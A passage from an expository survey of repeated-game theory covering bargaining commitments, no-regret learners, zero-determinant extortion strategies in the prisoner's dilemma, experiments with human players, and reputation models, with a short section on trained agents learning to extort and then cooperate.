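These theorems concern worst cases. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis say they constructed their games for the proof and that the games grow with the number of rounds. The loss they prove unavoidable is also small, at most about 0.02 per round when the planner's payoffs run from 0 to 1. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, they show that the planner doesn't need to plan ahead, because playing the best reply to the learner's current odds is close to optimal. The hardness result of Ahmadi and colleagues also covers such games, but the two results don't conflict. Ahmadi and colleagues study a learner that always plays the action with the best total payoff so far, which isn't a no-regret learner.

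To see how much switching gains in ordinary games, Ahmadi and colleagues computed the bonus against that simple learner in 500 games for each setting, with payoffs drawn at random between −1 and 1. The average bonus was substantial when one side's gain was the other's loss, and it grew with the number of actions. When the two sides' payoffs were independent, it was consistently low regardless of the number of actions. In both cases it was roughly proportional to the number of rounds.

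The larger of these gains probably depends on how predictable the learner is. It was measured in games of pure conflict, where Deng and colleagues proved that no strategy beats the commitment payoff in the long run against a no-regret learner, so a better learner would remove it. Bargaining is closer to the setting with the smaller gain, since both sides lose from a clash, but that setting used games with random payoffs, not bargaining games.

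### A counterpart that holds out

The learners described so far react to past play without considering what their reactions teach the other player. A flexible player that looked ahead might keep demanding 5 from someone who demands 7. This works if the other player is also a learner, because a demand of 7 that never succeeds will eventually fall to 5. Against a truly stubborn player, the flexible player forgoes 3 in every round and gains nothing. A flexible player that weighed the odds of each case would hold out for a while and then give in.

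Deng and colleagues proved that every no-regret learner gives way to a fixed demand, so a learner that holds out forever must accept some regret. Whether holding out is worth that regret depends on who the counterparts are. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) models this as a choice the learner makes in advance. The learner knows its own payoffs but only the probabilities of the other side's possible payoffs. It commits to a complete learning rule, and the other side then chooses its best reply to that rule.

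In the divide-10 game, suppose a share $s$ of counterparts always demand 7 and the rest study the player's rule before they act. A rule that gives way to any steady demand earns 3 from the stubborn counterparts and 1 from the others, who will demand 9. A rule that always demands 5 earns nothing from the stubborn ones and 5 from the others. The second rule earns more when $s$ is below 4/7, but only if the other side can see the rule or has enough rounds to work it out. A rule can also be firm without making the same demand every time. Extortionate strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, respond to the other side's moves so that the other side does best by accepting a smaller share.

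### Whether refusing to learn pays

When the counterpart is a no-swap-regret learner, one of the best replies is to play the commitment strategy in every round. Brown and colleagues used this result to study when neither of two such learners would gain by abandoning its learning rule. They found that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (an equilibrium in which neither player randomises), at least one side would do significantly better by playing its commitment strategy instead of learning.

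That result doesn't settle the question for the divide-10 game, which has pure equilibria, but arithmetic shows that at least one of two learners would gain by refusing to learn. Either could earn nearly 9 per round by switching to a fixed demand of 9 while the other keeps learning, and two learners who share 10 can't both be earning that already. If both switch, they get nothing. Choosing whether to learn therefore resembles the original choice between being stubborn and being flexible, because each player does better by doing the opposite of the other.

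In *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024) measure a player's temptation to abandon a learning rule as the ratio of the most it could earn by abandoning the rule to what it earns by following it. For two learners who split 10 evenly, the ratio is about 1.8. Bajaj and colleagues show that for two popular rules, fictitious play and regret matching, the ratio has no upper bound across games. They also construct two rules that, under mild assumptions, players have no incentive to abandon. If players may not see one another's actions perfectly, there are games in which no rule keeps the ratio within any fixed limit. *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) also analyses the choice of learning algorithm, but for players who may be unsure which game they are in. It treats a pair of algorithms as an equilibrium if neither player would gain by switching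 to another.

Learning very slowly is a milder form of refusing to learn. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), two firms choose in advance how fast their pricing algorithms adjust. The algorithms reach the competitive outcome at any speed, so the firms care only about the profits they earn on the way there. During that time, a firm whose algorithm hardly moves behaves much like a stubborn player, so its profits depend heavily on its starting point. In the two-firm market used earlier, a slow firm that starts at a quantity of 4.29 initially earns about 16.07 per round after its rival has adjusted. One that starts at 6 earns only 13.5, less than the 16 that two realists each earn.

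People who use learning agents to play for them can also choose what payoffs to report to those agents. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) examines when they do best to report truthfully. In the two-firm market, they do better by misreporting. An owner who tells its agent that $\alpha$ is 10.53 when it is really 10 deliberately creates the optimistic firm. If both agents settle on the best quantities given the $\alpha$ they were told, that owner earns 16.07 against a truthful rival. The bias lasts only if the agent learns which quantities to choose but never learns $\alpha$ itself.

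Two learners still need to settle which one gives way. *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (2023) proposes that each commit to leading or following for a set number of steps, then adjust based on how well that role did given the other's role. Followers update faster than leaders. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) describes an older program, Meta, that switches among learning from the opponent, playing cautiously, and a "determined" strategy of stubbornly playing its part of a Nash equilibrium. A program that could tell which opponent it faced would get a payoff of 7 against a learner and 3 against a stubborn player, and so avoid most of the clashes. But if two such programs start out firm, they clash until one switches, and the one that holds out longer gets the larger share.

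## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

An extortioner varies its moves from round to round but never changes its rule for choosing them. The best-studied examples come from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each. When the game is repeated, each player can respond to the other's earlier moves, and cooperating can become the better choice. The best-known such rule, tit-for-tat, copies the other player's last move.

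Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can use such a rule to fix the relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. A player's surplus is their average payoff minus 1, the payoff each would get if both always defected. An extortionate strategy makes its user's surplus a fixed multiple of the other player's, and this multiple is called the extortion factor, χ.

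### How one player fixes the shares

The table describes one of Press and Dyson's strategies, with an extortion factor of 3. It needs to remember only the previous round.

| Previous round | Extortioner's surplus | Other's surplus | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 times the other's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 (11/13) |
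| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 (1/2) |
| Only the other cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An extortioner's last move can be written as a chance of cooperating, 26/26 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. Subtracting this from the chance in the last column gives −4/26, −13/26, +7/26 or 0, which is the fourth column divided by 26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling. So the fourth column also averages zero, and the extortioner's average surplus is three times the other player's, however the other player behaves.

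Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) prove the general result this way in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. Press and Dyson's own proof sets a determinant, a quantity from matrix algebra, to zero, so they call the whole family zero-determinant strategies. The family includes tit-for-tat, which has a factor of 1, and strategies that hold the other player's payoff at any chosen level between 1 and 3.

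### Why the other player gives in

A player who treats the extortioner's rule as fixed can raise its own payoff by cooperating more. If it always defects, the extortioner soon does the same and both get 1 per round. If it cooperates at random in half the rounds, it averages 1.52 and the extortioner 2.56. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, and the player averages 1.91 while the extortioner averages 3.73. The player therefore does best by always cooperating, but still earns only about half as much as the extortioner.

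A player who always cooperates would lose by defecting even once. Defecting when the extortioner cooperates gains 2 immediately but cuts the extortioner's chance of cooperating in the next round from 11/13 to 1/2. That effect fades over the following rounds, but it lowers the player's later payoffs by about 2.45 in total, on average. Defecting when the extortioner also defects gains 1 immediately and loses about 1.91 later, on average.

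Only an adapter that compares whole strategies takes these later losses into account. The no-regret learners in the previous section compare single actions against the moves the other side actually made, and defecting gives a higher payoff against any given move. They would drift towards defection, and both players would end up with payoffs near 1.

In Press and Dyson's simulations with an extortion factor of 5, small improvements by the other player to its own strategy always led it to full cooperation, and the extortioner ended with 3.94 against 1.59. Press and Dyson have not proved that such improvements always lead to full cooperation. They did prove that a longer memory gives the other player no advantage against an extortioner that remembers one round, because any strategy with a longer memory does exactly as well as some strategy with a memory of one round.

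An extortioner can gain only so much, as in dividing 10. As the extortion factor grows, the extortioner's best payoff approaches 4.33, and the other player's approaches 1, which it could get by always defecting. As with a demand of 7, holding out makes sense only if the other side might back down, a case that Press and Dyson compare to the ultimatum game. It achieves nothing against an extortioner that has, in their words, "gone to lunch" and will not change its strategy.

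### How patient the players must be

The proof above assumes an endless game in which every round counts equally. If later rounds count for less, a player has more trouble making up an earlier loss. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and someone defects once against tit-for-tat, then cooperates. The defector gains a lead of 5. Tit-for-tat takes back 5 in the next round, but that is worth only 4.5 after discounting, so the defector stays ahead by 0.5.

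Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, work out exactly which payoff relations one player can enforce in a discounted game, and how high the discount factor must be for each. A player can enforce fewer relations as the discount factor falls. They prove that a player can enforce equal payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma only if the game is infinitely repeated without discounting, so tit-for-tat doesn't guarantee equal payoffs when there is any discounting.

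Extortion survives more impatience than equality does. When both players cooperate, an extortioner with a factor of 3 gets a surplus of 2, although three times the other's surplus would be 6. It is making a concession. If the other player then defects, the extortioner can recover the loss by withdrawing concessions it would otherwise have made later. A greedier extortioner has more to withdraw, while a player who only wants equality concedes nothing when both cooperate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the smallest discount factor that allows an extortion factor of χ works out to

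$$\frac{2\chi+3}{4\chi+1}$$

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's best average payoff | Other player's best average payoff | Smallest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.54 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 0.56 |

Dimou and McAvoy also show that a player cannot control more by remembering more. It can enforce any enforceable relation using only the other player's last action and the odds it used to choose its own action in the previous round. A computer can quickly check whether a given relation is enforceable.

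Extortion isn't possible in every game. Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose (2025), in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*, study firms that repeatedly choose how much of the same product to sell. They prove that a firm switching between two quantities can guarantee itself the average payoff of its rivals. It can't use such a strategy to claim a fixed multiple above 1 of their surplus. In their simulations, the strategy that matches the rivals' average led a single adaptive rival to collude, with both firms holding back sales to keep the price high, but it failed to produce collusion with two adaptive rivals.

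### Extortioners who meet each other

If extortion succeeds, it spreads through a population, and extortioners then meet each other. If each makes its own surplus three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero. Neither cooperates after a round in which both defected, so once that happens they defect forever and get 1 each per round.

A population of extortioners therefore can't keep out newcomers who cooperate. A lone player who always cooperates averages 1.91 among extortioners, who average about 1 themselves. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, conclude that extortioners with any finite extortion factor are never evolutionarily stable. A population of only extortioners and unconditional cooperators settles at 44% extortioners, with everyone averaging 2.52, much as stubborn and flexible players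 settle into a mixture in the divide-10 game. But a newcomer who always defects would average 3.22 in that population, so the mixture doesn't last once defectors appear.

Adami and Hintze tested a related strategy that holds the other player's payoff at 2. They matched it with Pavlov, a rule that repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1. The payoff-setter beats Pavlov 2.45 to 2 in every match. But two Pavlov players get 3 each, while two payoff-setters get only 2 each, so Pavlov drives out the payoff-setter whatever their starting shares. When they seeded simulated populations of 1,024 players with payoff-setters and let the strategies mutate, the payoff-setters evolved into a cooperative strategy that often forgives.

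A payoff-setter does better if it can recognise other payoff-setters and cooperate with them, like the newcomers with a secret handshake described earlier. It then beats players who always defect if it starts out as more than 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because opponents can evolve ways to counteract the recognition, for instance by imitating the signal.

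In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, a 2012 online discussion of Press and Dyson's paper, the game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the word "evolutionary" because Press and Dyson's opponents adapt as individuals, while evolution requires a population. Dyson commented on a tournament run by two biologists, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, that included extortionate and generous strategies. The extortionate strategy won many of its matches but had a low total score, while a generous one won few matches and scored high. Dyson concluded that the strategy with the better score does worse in evolution. That would be true only if strategies spread by winning matches, but in Adami and Hintze's models they spread by scoring points.

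Whether extortioners earn more than a lone cooperator depends on population size, because players don't play against themselves. In a population of $M$ players, the cooperator collects a surplus of 0.91 from each of the $M-1$ extortioners. Each extortioner collects 2.73 from the cooperator and nothing from the others. Extortioners therefore earn more in populations of two or three, the two types tie at four, and the cooperator earns more from five up. Hilbe and colleagues give the general form of this threshold for Pavlov, which always earns more than extortioners when $M$ exceeds $1+\chi$.

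They also simulated populations in which any strategy with a memory of one round could appear. Extortion was more common than chance would predict only in very small populations, up to about ten players with their parameters. In larger populations, Pavlov-like strategies took over and average payoffs rose.

Extortioners still affected larger populations. A population of constant defectors can stay that way for a long time, because Pavlov does badly among them. An extortioner among defectors earns exactly what they earn, so extortioners can become common there by chance. Once defectors are rare, Pavlov can displace the extortioners. Hilbe and colleagues describe extortion as a catalyst for cooperation, but never found it to be the most common strategy.

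Generous strategies, which do the opposite of extortion, succeed in the long run instead. When payoffs fall short of the 3 that each player gets from mutual cooperation, a generous player takes the larger share of the shortfall. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) finds that evolving populations spend a disproportionate amount of time near such strategies. Other strategies can replace the most robust of them only by chance, with no payoff advantage.

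### When one side changes more slowly

Extortioners do not play one another if they belong to a separate group, such as sellers who deal only with buyers. Hilbe and colleagues model a host species and the symbionts that live inside it, where every interaction is between the two species. When hosts extort, their symbionts become unconditional cooperators. A host can then get 5 instead of 3.73 by always defecting, but hosts that do so lose the cooperation that extortion had produced.

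Whether extortion lasts depends on how fast each side evolves. In the simulations, neither side could extort the other when both evolved at a similar pace. When symbionts evolved faster, they did better at first because they adjusted quickly to their hosts. In the long run, however, the hosts adopted extortionate strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. Biologists call this the Red King effect, in which the slower species gets the larger share. The hosts only need to evolve more slowly than their partners, which is a much weaker requirement than the lasting stubbornness assumed in the bargaining examples.

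### People against extortionate programs

The theory predicts that people who want to earn as much as possible will give in to an extortionate program. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested this with 60 German students. Each played 60 rounds for money against one of four programs. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program.

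The two extortionate programs had factors of 3 and 1.5. The two generous programs always cooperated after the other player cooperated, and sometimes after the other player defected. The table shows each program's actual earnings and its expected earnings against a person who always cooperated. The expected earnings assume payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, which fit the reported probabilities and earnings.

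| Program | Students | Chance of cooperating after both defected | Earned per round (cents) | Expected from a full cooperator (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (factor 3) | 16 | 0 | 19.2 | 37 |
| Mild extortion (factor 1.5) | 14 | 0 | 20.8 | 33 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 0.15 | 23.5 | 30 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 0.36 | 23.7 | 30 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the people they faced, as the theory guarantees. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because people cooperated with them in 67.7% of rounds, compared with 34.2% for the extortionate programs. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten. With the extortionate programs it rose only from 30.3% to 39.7%, an increase that could be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortionate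 programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous ones.

A person who cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the strongly extortionate program lost about 1.1 cents per round and cost the program about 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal to cooperate as punishment. They thought it unlikely that people simply lacked the time to learn that cooperating pays, because the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

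Ordinary reciprocity is a simpler explanation that fits much of the result. Overall, people cooperated 81.1% of the time when the program had cooperated in the previous round and 22.0% of the time when it hadn't. Someone who cooperated at exactly those rates, with no idea of extortion and no wish to punish it, would cooperate in about 33% of rounds against the strongly extortionate program and 65% against the strongly generous one, which is close to the gap in the experiment. The extortionate programs opened by defecting and never cooperated after both players had defected, so a person had to cooperate first, at a loss, to restart cooperation. The two percentages are averages over people who may have played very differently, so this calculation doesn't rule out punishment, but it shows that reciprocity could defeat an extortioner even if nobody noticed the extortion.

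Later experiments put people in the extortioner's role. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021, *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*) found that people tried to get more than their partners by cooperating less, but succeeded only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports a 2019 experiment in which partners often defected against extortionate players, although they would have earned more by cooperating. The extortionate players, who had a chance of an extra €10 for outcompeting their partners, did not become more cooperative in the last 19 of 49 rounds. Without the bonus, they earned significantly less than generous players in a comparison group, so extortion paid off only because the experimenters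 rewarded winning separately.

Power over the partner also makes extortion profitable. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), one side could replace its partner. Of the players with this power, 13 behaved extortionately and averaged 27.1 cents, while the 16 who didn't averaged 22.1. The extortioners' partners got only 16.1 cents, yet they cooperated at least as often as the non-extortioners' partners. A partner who can be replaced has more reason to accept a small share than the students had, because the program they played against could not leave.

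People may also choose extortioners to act for them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, also from 2016, groups elected representatives to play a game in which all groups had to contribute towards a common target. The elected representatives tended to contribute less for their own group and get the other groups to make up the difference.

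### Selection among ways of learning

An extortioner profits because its partner cares only about its own payoff. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) uses simulations to examine whether such selfish learning would persist if learning rules were also subject to selection. In the model, a selfish learner repeatedly considers a slightly altered version of its strategy and adopts it if it would earn more against the current opponent.

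McAvoy and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations of a prisoner's dilemma between two selfish learners who started from random strategies. Most runs ended in mutual defection, and only about 6% ended in mutual cooperation. Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised the other's by 2, so each player got 0 from mutual defection instead of the 1 they would have got from mutual cooperation.

They compared this with a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. When the two payoffs are close, a player using this rule adopts changes that raise their total. When one player is well ahead, it adopts changes that narrow the gap. If even one of the two players learned this way, most pairs ended up cooperating. Starting from mutual defection, the fair learner begins to cooperate now and then, which initially lowers its own payoff. It also comes to cooperate conditionally, until cooperating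 is the selfish learner's best response. An extortioner also influences its partner by cooperating conditionally, but the fair learner doesn't take a larger share.

The rule worked in other games too. In one game, players do best by taking turns cooperating, which gives them 1.25 each. Two selfish learners instead cooperated in every round and got 1 each in over 99% of runs. When one of them was a fair learner, over 99% of runs reached 1.25. The rule was less reliable in the stag hunt, where both players do well if both cooperate but a lone cooperator gets the worst payoff. Even two fair learners could get stuck at a poor outcome in that game.

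McAvoy and colleagues then let players switch learning rules based on the payoffs each rule had produced. When learning rules changed about as fast as strategies, selection favoured selfish learning. When they changed more slowly, fair learners repeatedly invaded, and selfish learning was unstable in most of the classic two-player games. The speed probably matters because fair learners make concessions before they benefit, so a quick comparison would count mainly the concessions. The contest included only these two rules, so it doesn't show how fair learners would do against a rule designed to extort.

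### Agents that adapt within a game

AI agents can adapt in two ways. Training changes a neural network's internal settings over many games, and a trained network can also adjust its behaviour during a single game in response to earlier moves. This second kind of adaptation, called in-context learning, makes an agent vulnerable to extortion even when its settings no longer change. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied the consequences in prisoner's dilemma games of 100 rounds.

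Weis and colleagues trained agents in a mixed pool. Each learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple program with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome. The agents had to work out from the moves alone which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to cooperate with each other under both of the training methods tried.

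Agents that trained only against another learning agent ended up defecting. So did agents that trained in the mixed pool but knew from the start of each game who their opponent was. Neither group needed to infer anything during a game, so Weis and colleagues argue that cooperation depended on the agents' ability to adapt as they played.

They tested that explanation in three steps, each with 10 random starting points:

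1. They trained an agent only against the random programs. It learned to identify each program within a game and to move towards the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, getting a larger share by exploiting the frozen agent's tendency to adapt.
3. They took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, within individual games and over the course of training.

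The third step is consistent with the population results, in which two extortioners get 1 each. Those extortioners followed fixed rules, while the trained agents could still change. An agent that faces an extortioner earns more by cooperating, with an average of up to 1.91 instead of 1 when the extortion factor is 3, so each agent's extortion rewarded the other for cooperating. One agent could have given way while the other held firm, as in the divide-10 game, but Weis and colleagues report that training moved both towards cooperation.

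Weis and colleagues expect the same process to work for foundation models, which already adapt in context and train on varied data. Their own agents, however, were small networks playing a single game with two possible moves, and the programs in their pool reacted only to the previous round. An agent that stopped adapting after the second step would have kept its larger share against the frozen agent, so cooperation here depends on extortioners continuing to train against one another.

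## Reputation over many meetings

A stubborn player can profit from one-time counterparts because its record is public, but that record shows only what the player did. A flexible player can also demand 7 for a while so that others come to expect it. The learners described earlier give way to either kind of player. A counterpart that thinks about motives has to judge how likely the next demand is to be 7, knowing that the player may only be pretending to be stubborn. In economists' models, a player's reputation is the probability, based on its past behaviour, that others assign to its being truly committed.

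### One patient player and a queue of counterparts

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) studies a patient player who stays for the whole game and meets a new counterpart in every round. Each counterpart knows what happened before but cares only about its own round. In the divide-10 game, suppose the patient player chooses between demanding 5 and 7, and each counterpart between 3 and 5. As before, a counterpart does better by demanding 3 if it thinks the chance of facing a demand of 7 is above 0.4.

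If everyone is certain that the patient player is flexible, an even split in every round is an equilibrium, and the player can't escape it by demanding 7. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, point out that the game remaining after any history is identical to the original game. Even after a hundred demands of 7, the next counterpart has no reason to expect another such demand.

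A small doubt changes this. Suppose counterparts start with a prior (an initial probability) of 1% that the player is truly committed to 7.

1. A counterpart that resists by demanding 5 must have put the chance of a 7 at 0.4 or less.
2. A committed player is certain to demand 7. If a 7 comes, Bayes' rule for updating probabilities divides the player's reputation by the chance that the counterpart had given to a 7. Dividing by 0.4 or less multiplies the reputation by at least 2.5.
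3. Five resisted demands therefore raise the reputation from 1% to at least 2.5%, 6.3%, 15.6%, 39.1% and finally 97.7%.
4. A sixth would push it above 100%, which is impossible. After at most five clashes, every counterpart settles for 3.

In the worst case for the player, all five clashes come at the start. With a discount factor of 0.99, it still averages at least $7 \times 0.99^5$, or about 6.66 per round. A flexible player must also earn at least this much in every Nash equilibrium, since otherwise it would switch to copying a committed one. Levine and Fudenberg prove more generally that the guaranteed payoff approaches the commitment payoff as the discount factor approaches 1.

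The guarantee depends only weakly on the prior. Even if the prior is one in a million, counterparts can resist 15 times and the player still averages at least 6.02. Mailath and Samuelson stress that the counterparts' other suspicions don't matter, so counterparts may also suspect the player of being any number of other strange types.

A greedier reputation takes longer to build. A counterpart that chooses between 1 and 5 gives in to a demand of 9 only when it puts the chance of a 9 above 0.8, so with a 1% prior it can resist up to 20 times. A player with a discount factor of 0.99 can still guarantee itself 7.36 by demanding 9, compared with 6.66 by demanding 7. With a discount factor of 0.95, it can guarantee itself only 3.23 by demanding 9, compared with 5.42 by demanding 7.

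Schmidt (1992), a working paper that restates the argument, explains that counterparts only have to stop thinking a 7 unlikely. They don't need to be convinced that the commitment is real. If flexible players always copy committed ones, a 7 gives no evidence of which kind a player is, and the reputation stays at 1%. Every counterpart still settles for 3 from the first round, because it expects a 7 from both kinds.

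### When the counterpart is patient too

A counterpart that will meet the same player again may resist even when it is sure the player will keep the commitment. Mailath and Samuelson show this with an example adapted from Schmidt. Each cell of the table gives the player's payoff, then the counterpart's. The table has −7 where their example allows a range of values.

| | Counterpart plays Left | Counterpart plays Centre | Counterpart plays Right |
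|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays Top | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| Player plays Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The player would like to commit to Top, since the counterpart's best response is Left, which gives both 10. The counterpart thinks there is an 80% chance that the player is flexible, a 10% chance that the player is committed to Top, and a 10% chance that the player is a punisher. A punisher plays Top as long as the counterpart alternates between Left and Right, but otherwise switches to Bottom for good.

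In one equilibrium the counterpart alternates and averages 9.5. Always playing Left would bring it at most 9.1, because it might be facing the punisher. The flexible player plays Top in every round and averages only 1.5. All three kinds of player behave identically as long as the counterpart alternates, so the counterpart never learns that its fear of the punisher was probably groundless.

Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, identified the games in which the counterpart has no reason to fear giving in. In these games the commitment already holds the counterpart down to its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other side can force on it, so nobody can threaten it with anything worse. The player then gets at least its commitment payoff, provided it is sufficiently more patient than the counterpart.

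The divide-10 game meets Schmidt's condition if 7 is the largest demand that anyone can make. If demands of 9 are possible, a counterpart could refuse to concede 7 for fear of facing 9 later. According to Mailath and Samuelson, a player with a reputation for demanding 7 is then guaranteed only what it gets from the worst response that still gives the counterpart its minimax payoff, which is now 1. The counterpart gets 3 each time it accepts, so it needs to accept only a third of the time to average 1, and the player's guarantee falls to about 2.33. A player with a reputation for demanding 9 is still guaranteed nearly 9, so reputation protects the largest demand better than a moderate one.

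A committed player that also punishes can do better. Mailath and Samuelson describe a type, devised by Evans and Thomas, that responds to each refusal with a longer punishment than the last. If counterparts think this type is possible, and both sides are very patient but the player is the more patient, the player can get almost the highest payoff that still leaves the other side its minimax payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, that maximum is 4.33 per round, the same limit as for extortion. Mailath and Samuelson caution that people are less likely to suspect someone of being this elaborate type than of being simply stubborn.

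The guarantee is weakest when both sides are equally patient. Thomas and Cripps (1997), in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, found equilibria in which the player building a reputation gets little more than its minimax payoff. Pei (2023) presents an example of theirs in which both players get 1 if the player chooses Top and the counterpart chooses Left, and both get 0 otherwise. The player is committed to Top with a small probability. A short-sighted counterpart would choose Left at once, because no other choice can earn it anything.

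A patient counterpart may choose Right for a long time if it expects a flexible player to reveal itself at some point by choosing Bottom, and then to reward a counterpart that had been choosing Right but never again cooperate with one that had chosen Left. With a discount factor of 0.99, this reward is so much larger than one round's payoff that a 1% chance of Bottom is enough to keep the counterpart choosing Right in the last round of resistance. Seeing Top is then almost no evidence of commitment. Earlier rounds need a somewhat larger chance, but by the same calculation, a counterpart with a 1% prior that the player is committed can hold out for about 170 rounds, which leaves the player an average payoff of about 0.18 instead of 1.

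Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005), in *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests*, report Chan's finding that this failure is the rule. When both sides are equally patient, a wide range of payoffs is possible in equilibrium, except in two kinds of game. In the first, the player commits to an action that is best for it whatever the counterpart does. In the second, which Chan called strictly conflicting interests, the commitment gives the player the most it could get in any outcome the counterpart would tolerate, and gives the counterpart only its minimax payoff. Cripps and colleagues proved that in the second kind of game the player gets nearly its commitment payoff if both sides are patient enough and other strange types are unlikely.

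The divide-10 game qualifies if 7 is the largest possible demand, and it shows why the counterpart can't hold out for long. In the last round in which the counterpart resists, a flexible player that demands 7 gets nothing, but it then gets 7 in every later round. It will demand 5 instead, and reveal that it is flexible, only if it can still get nearly 7 of the 10 in later rounds. That leaves the counterpart with barely more than the 3 it would have got by conceding, and the extra is worth at most 5 in total over all later rounds, however patient the counterpart is. The counterpart therefore resists only if the chance of a 5 in that round is at least 30%, compared with the 1% chance of Bottom in the other game. At 30%, each demand for 7 is strong evidence of commitment, so the resistance soon ends.

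This result requires that only one side might be committed. Cripps and colleagues conjecture that if both might be, the two sides first try to outlast each other.

### Testing whether the commitment is real

A counterpart can test a commitment only by resisting it. If it resists a demand of 7 for one round, it loses 3 and the player loses 7. If the player then gives in and splits evenly from then on, the counterpart gains 2 in every later round. One test is worthwhile if the chance that the player gives in is above about 1.5% with a discount factor of 0.99, or above about 17% with a discount factor of 0.9.

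A counterpart that meets the player only once never gains from a test of this kind, because it loses the 3 and any benefit goes to later counterparts. In Levine and Fudenberg's model, counterparts therefore resist only when they expect a 5 in their own round. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, note that such short-lived players may care about their place in the queue. With a 1% prior, up to five early counterparts clash with the player and get nothing, while later ones get 3 each.

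A single test may not reveal much either. A flexible player that gives in gets 5 per round from then on. If it holds firm through $k$ more clashes and then gets 7 per round, its discounted average is $7\delta^k$ per round, where $\delta$ is its discount factor. Holding firm is better for up to 33 more clashes at $\delta = 0.99$ and up to three at $\delta = 0.9$. A patient imitator that expects only a few tests will pass all of them, just as a committed player would, so the counterpart learns something only from tests that a flexible player would sometimes fail.

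This gives the counterpart a reason to test often and to make that known. If it demands 5 in a random 30% of rounds, a player who always demands 7 averages 4.9, less than the 5 from an even split. A flexible player that knows this would stop pretending to be committed. Against a truly committed player, the policy reduces the counterpart's own average from 3 to 2.1. The counterpart gains on average if more than about 31% of the players who demand 7 are only pretending. A series of different counterparts would find this policy hard to sustain, because each would rather take the 3 than test.

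Schmidt (1992) gives one reason why even a patient counterpart eventually stops testing the commitment. The counterpart discounts the future, so a test is worthwhile only if its benefit comes soon enough. Once the counterpart is nearly certain that the player will keep to the commitment for a long time, further tests only cost it money.

### When others see conduct only through noise

The models so far assume that everyone sees each action exactly. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson instead assume that counterparts see a signal that is sometimes wrong, and prove that a false reputation eventually disappears. Their theorem applies only to commitments that a flexible player would be tempted to break. In the divide-10 game, as noted earlier, a flexible player has no such temptation, so a false reputation for demanding 7 can last.

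The simplified two-firm market used earlier meets that condition, because a leader who earns 5 by selling a lot could earn 6 by selling its usual amount while the rival cuts back. Suppose a new rival arrives each round and sees only noisy readings of the leader's past sales.

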